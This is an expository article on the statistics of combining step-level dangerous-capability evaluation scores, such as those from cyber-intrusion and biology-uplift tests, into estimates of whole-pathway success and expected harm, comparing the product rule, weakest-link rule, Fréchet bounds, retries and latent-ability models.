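# Combining Step-by-Step Capability Scores into an Estimate of Whole-Pathway Success

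## What is being combined: steps, scores and pathways

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a pathogen. Developers and government institutes run these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs and, sometimes, whether to release it. These harms take several steps. A network intruder, for example, has to find a way in, move from one machine to the next and gain control of the systems that matter, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. Most tests cover one step at a time, so someone has to combine the step results into a judgment about the whole sequence. The rule they use to combine them can easily change the answer by a factor of three.

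### Why evaluators test steps separately

Some harmful sequences are too dangerous to test from end to end. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said it might use proxies in such cases, which are safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Time and money also limit testing. AISI could finish a set of automated tests within a few days, but it did not think it practical to run studies comparing people with and without AI help in every domain of concern. Ideally, evaluators would test each step in conditions close to real ones, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues regard even that as intractable in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

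Even when a longer run is safe and affordable, it may succeed too rarely to be informative. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, 77 with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks of a workflow that models making a virus. Four people with AI succeeded, and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They later calculated that, with only nine successes in total, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

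Across the 22 smaller steps that made up the tasks, the group with AI was ahead at 21. Because the steps follow one another, those 21 leads are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, but the count of full successes had shown no sign of a lead. Even the full successes didn't cover the whole pathway, because participants did the tasks as separate exercises and never joined them into one continuous workflow.

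### Why a decision needs the whole

A model can score well on single tasks but complete a whole pathway much less often. In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model from Anthropic. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which it has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden token. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it completed 22 steps on average and finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as length, so the gap between 73 and 30 percent can't be attributed to the chaining of steps alone. With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the completion rate is also wide, from about 7 to 65 percent. Anyone deciding whether the model could take over such a network unaided needs the rate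 of complete success, but often has only something like the single-task score.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares a similar pair of results in biology. Non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on completing the work. Looking only at the written protocols would have given a very different view of the risk.

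Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model. Decision-makers need the output, which is the likelihood and amount of harm. Developers' own safety policies mostly use only the input, setting thresholds for what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, calls for an explicit estimate of the probability and magnitude of harm for each risk model.

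### Pathway, step and component score

A *pathway* is a sequence of steps, all of which must succeed for a given harm to occur. The analyst chooses where one step ends and the next begins. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that small steps are easier for experts to estimate and match the narrow tasks in existing tests. But small steps also commit the analyst to one method and leave out others that would have worked. And if each expert pictures a different mechanism, their estimates may not fit any single real case when combined.

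A *component score* is the measured success rate of a model, or of a person using it, on tasks that stand for one step. These tasks can differ from the real step. The network in AISI's simulation had no active defenders, for instance, so a score on it probably overstates the model's chances against a well-guarded company. Some scores are not success rates. *FUSE* (2026), a framework that reports results stage by stage along a misuse path, includes a composite that multiplies how often a model complies with harmful requests by how severe its answers are. The result is in rubric points per query, so it can't be multiplied with other steps' scores to get a chance of success.

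A pathway may also include a step that nobody has tested. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, criticized cyber evaluations as ad hoc and lacking systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. An analyst who multiplies only the available scores is in effect giving the untested step a probability of 1.

### Marginal and conditional probability

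The *marginal step probability* is the chance that a step succeeds, averaged over all cases, whatever happened at the other steps. The *conditional step probability* is the chance that it succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose a commuter takes a bus to the station and then a train. Over 100 working days, the bus is punctual on 80 and the train is punctual on 80, so the marginal probability of a punctual train is 0.80. Snow tends to delay both on the same days. The train was punctual on 76 of the 80 days when the bus was punctual, so the conditional probability of a punctual train given a punctual bus is 76/80, or 0.95. The whole journey worked on 76 of the 100 days, which matches 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Someone with only separate records for the bus and the train would multiply 0.80 by 0.80 and expect it to work on 64 days.

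An evaluator who wants to test the third step of a pathway separately usually sets up the first two by hand and starts every run from there. The resulting score is a marginal probability, rather than one conditional on success in the earlier steps, because it includes cases in which the model would have failed earlier. Those may be the hard cases.

Some published success rates for a step also include failures at earlier steps. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If the success rate for virus production is calculated over everyone in the trial, a person stuck at cell culture counts as a failure at both steps. That rate is closer to the chance of passing two steps in a row than to the chance of passing one, so multiplying it by the cell-culture rate would count the same failures twice.

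### What a score of 60 percent can mean

Suppose two models each try every task in a 100-task test ten times, and both score 60 percent. The first solves each task in six of its ten tries, while the second solves 60 of the tasks every time and never solves the other 40.

The two models behave differently once an attacker can try again. Given three independent tries per task, the first model solves about 94 percent of tasks (1 − 0.4³), while the second still solves 60 percent. If retries take little effort and go unnoticed, the step is hardly an obstacle for the first model. If a single failure alerts the defenders, the attacker effectively has one attempt, and the difference between the models mostly disappears. It is also unclear whether the 40 tasks the second model never solves come from hard settings that would defeat it at other steps too.

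Reported averages usually don't distinguish a model that always solves some tasks and never solves others from one that solves every task some of the time. AISI's 73 percent is an average over tasks and about five runs of each, so it could come from either kind of model or anything between them. Success rates for each task would show which. Murray and colleagues lean towards the always-or-never reading when they ask experts for estimates. They ask them to imagine a model that solves a given task and any easier ones more than nine times in ten, but mostly fails at harder ones. Scores for people need similar care. In the laboratory trial, 68.8 percent of the group with AI succeeded at cell culture, but they had unlimited attempts over eight weeks, so the success rate of a single attempt may be far lower.

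### Five rules and one example

The *product rule* estimates pathway success by multiplying the step probabilities. Murray and colleagues use it for a single chain, with each probability conditional on success at the earlier steps. An analyst who has only separate test scores must use marginal probabilities instead.

The *weakest-link rule* takes the lowest step score as its estimate of pathway success. It is based on the idea of a *bottleneck*, a step so much less likely to succeed than the others that they hardly matter.

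An *all-steps threshold* counts the pathway as within reach only if every step score passes a set mark. It gives a yes or no instead of a probability, and evaluators can choose the mark before seeing any results.

A *fault tree* is a diagram that shows how component events combine to produce an outcome. Its AND gates require all their inputs to occur, while its OR gates require only one. Unlike a plain chain of steps, it can represent an attacker with two alternative ways in.

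A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables and their direct dependencies, with a probability table or distribution for each variable. An analyst can add a variable, such as the attacker's skill, that raises the chance of success at several steps.

Unlike the three simpler rules, the two diagrams need more information than a list of scores. A model might, for example, score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on the five steps of a pathway.

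| Rule | Result | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15 | About 15 attempts in 100 succeed |
| Weakest-link rule | 0.5 | Half of all attempts succeed |
| All-steps threshold of 0.5 | Passed | The pathway is within reach |
| All-steps threshold of 0.6 | Failed | The pathway is out of reach |

Every row uses the same data. A safety team that wanted to hold the model back could cite the second or third row, and a product team that wanted to ship it could cite the first or fourth, without either team misreporting a score. The rows differ in how they relate success at one step to success at the next, which the five scores don't measure. If the scores are read as marginal probabilities, the true probability of whole-pathway success could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

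### What a pathway estimate leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of pathway success is only one factor in the risk. The standard formula is

expected harm = attempts × success probability × harm per success

where attempts are those made over some period, usually a year. In their own version Murray and colleagues split the attempts into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, because AI might draw in new people and might also let each of them work faster.

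Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 groups each make five attempts a year and each success costs its victim $1 million. The expected annual harm is $15 million if the success probability is 0.15, and $50 million if it is 0.5, the weakest-link figure for the same five scores. If AI doubles the number of attempts but leaves the success probability at 0.15, the expected harm doubles to $30 million, yet tests of the steps would show no change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this "volume uplift" in its cyber models and distinguishes it from "efficacy uplift", a rise in the chance that an attack succeeds. *Uplift* is the increase in success that access to an AI system gives an actor over what they could do without it; here the term also covers increases in the number of attacks. The models also include "target uplift" for the ability to attack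 larger and better defended victims, which mainly affects the harm per success.

The factors also depend on one another. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for authorizing AI systems, Srivastava (2026) writes the misuse version as a product of three terms: the probability of an attempt, the probability of success given the attempt and the controls in place, and the expected severity given success. He warns that the probability of an attempt can change, since people respond to what a system can do and to how well its owners guard it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own models leave out a related effect, which is that more actors would presumably try a pathway that works more often.

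Expected harm is an average, and averages can mislead for rare catastrophes. Suppose one group makes ten attempts on one target, with a success probability of 0.15. The expected number of successes is 1.5 under both meanings of a score, but the chance of at least one success differs. If the attempts are independent, that chance is about 80 percent. If 0.15 means that attempts always succeed on 15 percent of targets and never succeed on the rest, the chance is 15 percent no matter how many times the group tries.

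## Multiplying probabilities and taking the weakest step

For the five scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the product rule gave a pathway success of about 0.15 and the weakest-link rule gave 0.5. Each rule is correct under a different assumption about how success at one step relates to success at the others. Probability theory shows what these assumptions are and how far off each rule can be when its assumption fails.

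### The chain rule

Multiplying conditional step probabilities gave the right answer for the commuter's journey (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76), and it works for any number of steps:

P(all n steps succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

The vertical bar means "given success at". The formula is the *chain rule*, and it is exact however the steps are related, because each factor counts only the attempts that succeeded at every earlier step.

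Separate tests supply marginal step probabilities instead. Multiplying those is sure to give the right answer only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at some steps leaves the chance of success at the others unchanged. For two steps, the error is a single term:

P(both steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two steps tend to succeed on the same attempts, and negative if success at one tends to go with failure at the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extremes with a fair coin. Each step succeeds on one side of the coin, so each has a marginal probability of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the pathway succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the pathway never succeeds.

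Multiplying along a chain also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. AI agents often repeat a failed action or change their plan, and Lin and colleagues note that one failed step then doesn't determine the outcome. An evaluator can account for this by counting a step as a success if it works within the number of tries a real attacker would have. The step tests must then allow that many tries.

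### The range that the scores allow

Even someone who knows nothing about how the steps are related can put limits on the answer. These are the *Fréchet bounds*, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because every successful attempt has to pass the weakest step, so full successes can't be more common than passes at that step. The lower bound comes from adding the steps' failure probabilities, which are 1 − pᵢ for step i. The chance that at least one step fails is at most their sum, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ), so the chance that no step fails is at least 1 minus that sum, which is the expression on the left.

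The five example scores add up to 3.5, and n − 1 is 4, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 0.5. Both values are possible. Out of 100 targets, the five steps would fail on 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If the easier steps fail only on targets where the hardest step also fails, the pathway works on the remaining 50. If the 150 failures are instead spread so that every target has at least one, the pathway never works.

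Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that the lower bound is zero whenever the average step score is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five steps. The range is much narrower when scores are high. With five steps at 0.98 each, the pathway's probability of success is between 0.90 and 0.98.

Testing several steps on the same cases narrows the range. For a four-stage pipeline of AI agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee a success rate of only 25 percent from the results for single stages and pairs of stages. Adding the results for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41 percent. Results for pairs can still leave a wide range. In another of their examples, three steps each succeed 60 percent of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5 percent of the time, so all three could succeed together anywhere from 33 to 46.5 percent of the time.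 The product rule would give 22 percent, which is below that range.

### When the weakest step gives the right answer

The weakest-link rule takes the upper Fréchet bound, which is the success rate at the hardest step, as its estimate of pathway success. By the chain rule, actual pathway success equals that rate multiplied by the chance of passing all the other steps given success at the hardest one. The estimate is therefore exact only if everyone who passes the hardest step also passes the others. This is roughly true of a high jump, where anyone who can clear two metres can clear the lower bars. It is less plausible for a pathway whose steps need different abilities, since a person might pass the hardest step and still fail an easier one that needs a different ability.

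When one step is a bottleneck, it hardly matters whether the steps are independent. If four steps score 0.99 and the fifth scores 0.1, the probability of pathway success must be between 0.06 and 0.10, and the product rule gives 0.096. The two rules differ most for long pathways without a bottleneck. For twenty steps at 0.9 each, the weakest-link rule gives 0.9 and the product rule gives 0.12.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the pathway. If a step with a success rate of 0.5 is split into two halves that always succeed or fail together, each half scores 0.5 and the product falls to 0.25, although the task is the same. If the halves are instead independent and equally hard, each scores about 0.71, so the product stays at 0.5 but the weakest-link estimate rises to 0.71. Describing a pathway in more detail can therefore make it look harder when the scores are multiplied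 and easier when the weakest step is used.

### Why the product is often too low

Someone who is good at one step of an attack is often good at the next, and a poorly defended target may be easy at every stage. When steps are dependent in this way, multiplying their marginal probabilities underestimates the chance of completing the whole pathway. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966), a Boeing research report, gives a general condition under which this holds.

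Write 1 for success at a step and 0 for failure. Now take any two quantities calculated from these results that never go down when a step changes from failure to success, such as the number of steps passed. The step results are *associated* if every such pair of quantities has a covariance of zero or more. To get the bound, let one quantity be the result of step 1 and the other be 1 if all later steps succeed and 0 otherwise. Since their covariance is not negative,

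P(all n steps succeed) ≥ p₁ × P(steps 2 to n all succeed)

Applying the same argument to step 2, then step 3 and so on gives P(all n steps succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. In the running example, association therefore narrows the possible range from 0–0.5 to 0.15–0.5. The product rule gives the low end of the narrower range, which is exact when the steps are independent, and the weakest-link rule gives the high end, which is exact when success at a harder step guarantees success at every easier one.

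*Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) set out the general theory of association. Independent quantities are associated, and so are any results that never decrease as those quantities increase. If success at each step depends on one shared skill and on separate luck, and more of either never hurts, then the step results are associated.

Checking the steps two at a time isn't enough to establish association. For example, three steps might be tested on 100 targets. On 20 targets, only steps 1 and 2 succeed; on another 20, only steps 1 and 3; on another 20, only steps 2 and 3; and on the last 40, none. Each step succeeds on 40 targets, and each pair succeeds together on 20, more than the 16 expected under independence. Every pair is positively correlated, but the whole pathway never succeeds, even though the product rule predicts 6.4 successes.

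Multiplying step probabilities usually underestimates whole-pathway success when errors are positively correlated. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, argues instead that such errors make long tasks fail more often than independent errors would. The paper is right that correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more between runs. But for the same average number of failures, this usually means that the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs have none. If two steps each fail 10 percent of the time, the success rate is 81 percent when errors are independent and 90 percent when they always coincide.

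Experiments with AI agents have found strong positive dependence. In an experiment with 18,000 two-agent tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the dependence. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed single segments of a workflow 94.9 percent of the time. Multiplying that rate over a chain of 20 segments predicts a pass rate of about 35 percent. The actual rate was 72.7 percent, although the grading of chains skipped some of the earlier checks.

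Esary and colleagues called a related lower bound on the reliability of a system "conservative", as engineers usually want. Someone who underestimates how often a machine works will build in extra safety. In a misuse pathway, though, success is the harm, so the same underestimate makes the danger look smaller than it is. (Where an attacker has alternative routes and needs only one to work, positive dependence has the opposite effect, and assuming independence overstates success.)

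### When the product is too high

Steps can also compete for a limited resource, such as time. Joag-Dev and Proschan's *Negative Association of Random Variables* studies this opposite kind of dependence, under which the product of the marginal probabilities is an upper bound on the joint probability. This dependence arises, for example, when a fixed number of items is divided among categories, so that more in one means fewer in the others.

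Suppose an attacker has ten hours for two steps. In half of all attempts, the first step gets seven hours and the second gets three. In the other half, the times are reversed. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 given seven hours and 0.3 given three, so each has a marginal probability of 0.6 and the product is 0.36. But every attempt has one rushed step, so the true probability of success is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. An evaluator who allowed seven hours for each step would measure 0.9 for both and get a product of 0.81, three times the true probability.

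That larger error comes from the test conditions. A separate test starts from a prepared state, so it misses whatever the earlier steps of a real attempt would have left behind, such as evidence. Suppose each of five steps works 90 percent of the time if nobody notices, and the risk of detection starts at 3 percent and rises by 3 points per step, reaching 15 percent at the fifth, as traces build up. A test that starts each step on a fresh system includes only the 3 percent risk. It gives a success rate of 87 percent per step and a product of 51 percent, but the real pathway succeeds only 37 percent of the time.

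Earlier steps can also leave flawed work that is good enough to continue with. Suppose a first step succeeds 80 percent of the time, but half of those successes contain a hidden flaw. If the second step succeeds 90 percent of the time on clean work and 50 percent on flawed work, the pathway succeeds 56 percent of the time. Multiplying the first step's score by the second step's clean-start score gives 72 percent.

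Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's own past errors affect its later work. They gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. They then edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors they added, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect with a correct history, got worse. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect may be weaker in current reasoning models. But the task is very simple, and a turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. In real work, a reasoning model would still have to either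 notice the earlier error or build on it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in programming. Edits by an agent using GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks produce more failed edits, which may explain part of the difference.

Carried-forward errors can also make the product too low. If any error ends the attempt, only error-free attempts reach the late steps, and they do better there than average. An evaluator who lets runs continue after errors includes runs with earlier errors in the late steps' average success rates, so multiplying those averages gives a product that is too low.

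### Noise in the scores

So far we have treated the step probabilities as exact, but real scores come from a limited number of trials. If evaluators run separate trials for each step, the errors in the scores are independent, and the product of the scores is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the product of the true marginal probabilities. That product may still not be the right estimate for the pathway. Any one result can also be far off. With ten trials per step in the running example, the product averages 0.15 but has a standard deviation of about 0.08.

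Small errors matter more as pathways get longer. Sinha and colleagues calculated how many steps a model can complete before its chance of full success drops to one half, assuming independent steps, constant accuracy and no self-correction. The formula is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. It gives about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 34 at 98 percent. A test would need a great many trials to tell those two accuracies apart.

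The minimum of several noisy scores is biased downwards, because the lowest score is likely to be below that step's true success rate by chance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that even tasks with identical true success probabilities can show different pass rates after a limited number of attempts. If five steps all have a true success rate of 0.6 and each gets ten trials, the lowest score averages about 0.42. With 100 trials each, it averages 0.54. In the running example, where the true rates differ, the lowest score averages 0.44 with ten trials per step, while the lowest true rate is 0.5.

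So a weakest-link estimate from small tests can fall below the true pathway success rate, even though the exact minimum never does. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running new trials on the lowest-scoring step and using only the new score. That score is unbiased for the step they retested, but if another step is actually weaker, the weakest-link estimate will tend to be a little high.

### Retries

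Of the two models that both scored 60 percent, retries helped only the one that solved every task some of the time. Most real steps are probably somewhere between those two cases. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries:

P(success within k tries) = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the chance of success on one try at a particular target, and the average runs over all targets. For a step that scores 0.5, five independent tries can raise success to 0.97 or leave it where it was:

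| How the 0.5 arises | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 0.5 chance | 0.50 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| Chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Half certain, half impossible | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the chance of failure after k tries is 1/(k + 1), which falls much more slowly than 0.5ᵏ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the same pattern in language models. On any single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with more tries, but the average failure rate over many problems can fall much more slowly because the hardest ones remain unsolved. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also includes a ceiling on the success rate that repeated tries can reach.

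Results on single tasks show how much models can differ in this respect. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gave models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model fully passed 19 tasks at least once but none of them every time. An Opus model passed 17 at least once, including 6 every time. Opus may still be able to pass the other 8 tasks, since a model with a 10 percent chance of passing a task would fail all eight attempts 43 percent of the time.

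Retries can matter more than the choice between multiplying and taking the minimum. If the steps in the running example are independent and every try at a step has the same chance of working, five tries per step raise the probability of pathway success from 0.15 to 0.96. If the attacker must start over after each failure, five attempts at the whole pathway raise it only to 0.56.

An attacker may have a limited number of tries for the whole pathway. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that when all the steps share a fixed number of retries, a longer chain leaves fewer for each. Dividing ten tries equally among the five example steps gives a pathway success probability of 0.54, although an attacker who could save unused tries for the harder steps would do better. The formula for independent tries also overestimates success if failed tries alert the defenders.

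## How shared skill and correlated difficulty bias the estimate

When steps tend to succeed together, multiplying their average scores underestimates whole-pathway success. Steps may succeed together for three reasons, each of which needs a different correction. Some actors or AI models are better than others at most steps (skill). Some targets or settings are harder than others at most steps (difficulty). And when one model attacks one target many times, some runs go well and others badly from early on (luck and early mistakes).

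### Skill, difficulty and luck

Suppose evaluators test two AI models on a five-step pathway, with half the targets easy and half hard. At every step, the strong model succeeds 90 percent of the time on easy targets and 50 percent on hard ones. The weak model's rates are 50 percent and 10 percent. For a given model and target difficulty, the steps are independent.

| What the step scores average over | Average step score | Product for five steps | True success rate |
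|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, all targets | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Strong model, all targets | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Strong model, easy targets | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In the bottom row only luck varies, so the product is exact. In the middle row the product is too low because easy targets are easy at every step. More than 90 percent of runs that have passed four steps are facing an easy target, so their chance of passing the fifth is well above the average of 0.7. The top row also mixes the two models, and the product is too low by a factor of five. The strong model's attempts on easy targets make up a quarter of attempts but produce 90 percent of the full successes.

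Differences in skill bias the product of the step scores only when those scores are averages over a mixed population, such as the participants in a trial or all the groups that might attempt an attack. An AI model working alone is a single actor, so its scores don't mix skill levels, though they usually still average over many targets. A developer deciding whether to release a strong model has no reason to average its scores with a weaker model's. Scores for people using a model do mix skill levels. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues averaged over novices, though their skills probably varied less than those of everyone who might try such work.

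The covariance term that the product leaves out for two steps divides into one part for each source:

covariance = part from skill + part from difficulty + part from luck

The skill part is the covariance of the actors' average scores at the two steps. The difficulty part is the covariance across targets for a given actor, averaged over actors. The luck part is the remaining covariance, across runs with the same actor and target. In the example, multiplying the success rates of the first two steps gives 0.25, skill and difficulty each add 0.04, and luck adds nothing, so the true rate is 0.33. To separate the three parts, an evaluator needs each actor to run both steps in sequence several times on each target.

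Luck can matter as much as skill or difficulty. Suppose the strong model misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and then fails every step, but otherwise never fails on an easy target. Each step still scores 0.9, but the pathway succeeds 90 percent of the time, not the 59 percent obtained by multiplying the scores. Separate step tests can't detect this because each starts a new run. For the same reason, they can't detect the carried-over errors that make the product too high. For a fixed actor and target, the product of the conditional probabilities is still correct, but separate scores can replace those probabilities only if nothing earlier in the run affects the later steps.

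The source of the correlation also determines what an attacker gains by trying again. Another run may go better by chance, and a new target may be easier, but neither makes the attacker more skilled. If the strong model's user can recognize easy targets and attack only those, the relevant success rate is 59 percent, not the 31 percent average over all targets.

### The latent-ability model

Shared skill has a simple mathematical form. Let θ stand for an actor's ability, and let pᵢ(θ) be the chance that an actor with that ability succeeds at step i. For a given θ the steps are independent, so that actor's chance of completing the pathway is the product of the n step probabilities. The success rate for the whole population is the average of those products:

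P = E[p₁(θ) × p₂(θ) × … × pₙ(θ)]

E means the average over everyone who makes an attempt. The product rule averages each step over this population and then multiplies the averages, which reverses the order of the two operations.

If every pᵢ rises with θ, P is at least as large as the product of the averages. Of any two actors, the more able one has the higher chance of success at both step 1 and step 2, so the difference between their chances at step 1 multiplied by the difference at step 2 is never negative. Averaged over pairs of actors picked at random, this product is twice the covariance of p₁ and p₂, so the covariance is zero or more and E[p₁p₂] ≥ E[p₁] × E[p₂]. Since p₁p₂ also rises with θ, the same argument applies to p₁p₂ and p₃, and so on up to pₙ. Esary and colleagues give a more general result.

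The condition that every pᵢ rises with θ can fail when actors specialize. Suppose half of them succeed 90 percent of the time at the first step and 10 percent at the second, and the other half do the reverse. The average success rate is 0.5 at each step, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but each actor's chance of passing both steps is 0.09. Specialists can avoid this by working together. The team is then the actor, and its chance at each step may be close to that of its best member at that step.

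The same formula applies to difficulty if θ stands for how weakly a target is defended. The condition can fail here too, for instance if companies that spend heavily on keeping intruders out neglect their internal defences.

The same bias arises with a single actor whose ability is unknown. An analyst might think a future AI model is equally likely to have a 50 percent pass rate on all ten steps of a pathway or a 90 percent pass rate on all ten. Multiplying the average rate of 70 percent across ten steps gives about 3 percent. The correct forecast averages the whole-pathway results for the two cases, 0.1 and 35 percent, and is about 17 percent. A simulation that draws each step's pass rate separately makes the same mistake and also averages about 3 percent.

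### A case with exact numbers

To see how the error grows with the number of steps, suppose each actor has the same success probability p at every step, but p differs between actors. Let it follow a Beta(4,1) distribution, which has density 4p³ between 0 and 1. The mean step success is then 0.8. Most actors are fairly good, and a minority are much weaker. The average chance of completing n steps is

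P = ∫₀¹ pⁿ × 4p³ dp = 4/(4 + n)

| Steps | Product of averages, 0.8ⁿ | True rate, 4/(4 + n) | True rate divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.17 | 14 |

The weakest-link rule gives 0.8 at every length, which is almost five times too high for twenty steps.

The true rate falls slowly because each step removes weaker actors. Of everyone who starts, 80 percent pass the first step. Of those who pass it, 83 percent pass the second, and the pass rate keeps rising, to 96 percent at the twentieth. By the chain rule, the product of the first n of these conditional probabilities is the true rate, exactly 4/(4 + n).

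The 19 percent of actors whose chance of passing a step is above 95 percent account for 71 percent of the successes over all twenty steps. An actor in the middle of the distribution passes a single step 84 percent of the time and completes all twenty about 3 percent of the time.

The correlation between any two step results in this population is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean step success. This gives 0.0267/0.16 = 1/6, or about 0.17. Over twenty steps, this correlation makes the product 14 times too low, even though researchers would usually call it weak.

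The correlation of 1/6 is between individual passes and failures. The correlation between abilities can be much higher. In this example it is perfect, because each actor has the same p at every step, and only luck lowers the correlation between results to 1/6. Studies that correlate AI models' average benchmark scores measure something close to the correlation between abilities, so using their figures in a formula for single results would greatly overstate the dependence between those results.

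Knowing the mean step success and the correlation between steps is not enough to determine how often actors complete the whole pathway. Two other populations each have a mean step success of 0.8 and a correlation of 1/6. In one, 40 percent of actors never fail and the rest pass each step two-thirds of the time, so 40 percent of attempts succeed over twenty steps. In the other, about 91 percent of actors pass each step 85 percent of the time and the rest pass it 27 percent of the time, so only 3.5 percent of attempts succeed. Success on a long pathway depends mostly on how many actors are nearly certain to pass each step. That is hard to measure with a few trials per person, because someone who succeeds 95 percent of the time will look much like someone who never fails.

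### Estimating each type of actor separately

One remedy is to estimate success separately for each type of actor, so that each average covers a narrower range of skill. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this for biological attacks but not for cyber attacks. In both domains they multiply conditional step probabilities, which they correctly describe as the exact chain rule. For biology, they also make each probability depend on the actor's tier, from novices with basic scientific training up to state programmes. They intend the conditional probabilities to include the effect of shared hands-on skill, which makes a team that gets through one laboratory stage more likely to get through the next. Their cyber model uses the same step probabilities for every tier, and they acknowledge that it neglects correlation between stages.

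Whether the biological version avoids the bias depends on how people estimate the probabilities. Novices differ in skill, so dividing actors into tiers removes only some of the variation. Suppose an expert has to estimate a novice's chance of success at the fourth stage given success at the first three. A novice who has got that far is unusually able, and the expert has to imagine that person rather than a typical novice. In the Beta(4,1) population, the correct estimate for the fourth stage is 0.88. An expert who pictured the average actor would say 0.80, and the product would again be too low, even though the estimate was labelled "conditional". The same mistake is possible in any staged model whose estimates cover actors of differing skill, such as the six-parameter model in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

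### When the product exaggerates uplift

An estimate can understate the chance of success and still overstate how much AI raises it. Analysts often express uplift as a ratio, such as "AI doubles the chance of success", and the product rule can make this ratio far too large.

Suppose AI raises the mean step success from 0.4 to 0.5 on a ten-step pathway. The product of the step means rises from 0.4¹⁰ to 0.5¹⁰, a factor of 9.3. Now suppose step success varies between actors according to a Beta(a,1) distribution. Its mean is a/(a + 1), so a mean of 0.4 requires a = 2/3 and a mean of 0.5 requires a = 1. The chance of completing n steps is a/(a + n).

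| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of averages | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 9.3 | 0.0009 |
| Beta(a,1) model | 0.063 | 0.091 | 1.45 | 0.028 |

The product overstates the ratio by a factor of about six and understates the absolute increase by a factor of about 33. An analyst who relied on it would report that AI had made a negligible risk nine times greater, whereas under the Beta model a substantial risk rose by less than half. Expected harm is calculated from the absolute increase, not the ratio.

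The ratio stays small because full successes come mainly from actors who rarely fail a step, while most of the improvement in the average comes from actors who are still unlikely to finish. The share of actors with a step success above 0.95 rises from 3.4 to 5 percent, which is proportionally close to the 1.45-fold increase in full successes. The ratio in this model never exceeds 1.5, however long the pathway, but the ratio of the products grows by a quarter with every added step.

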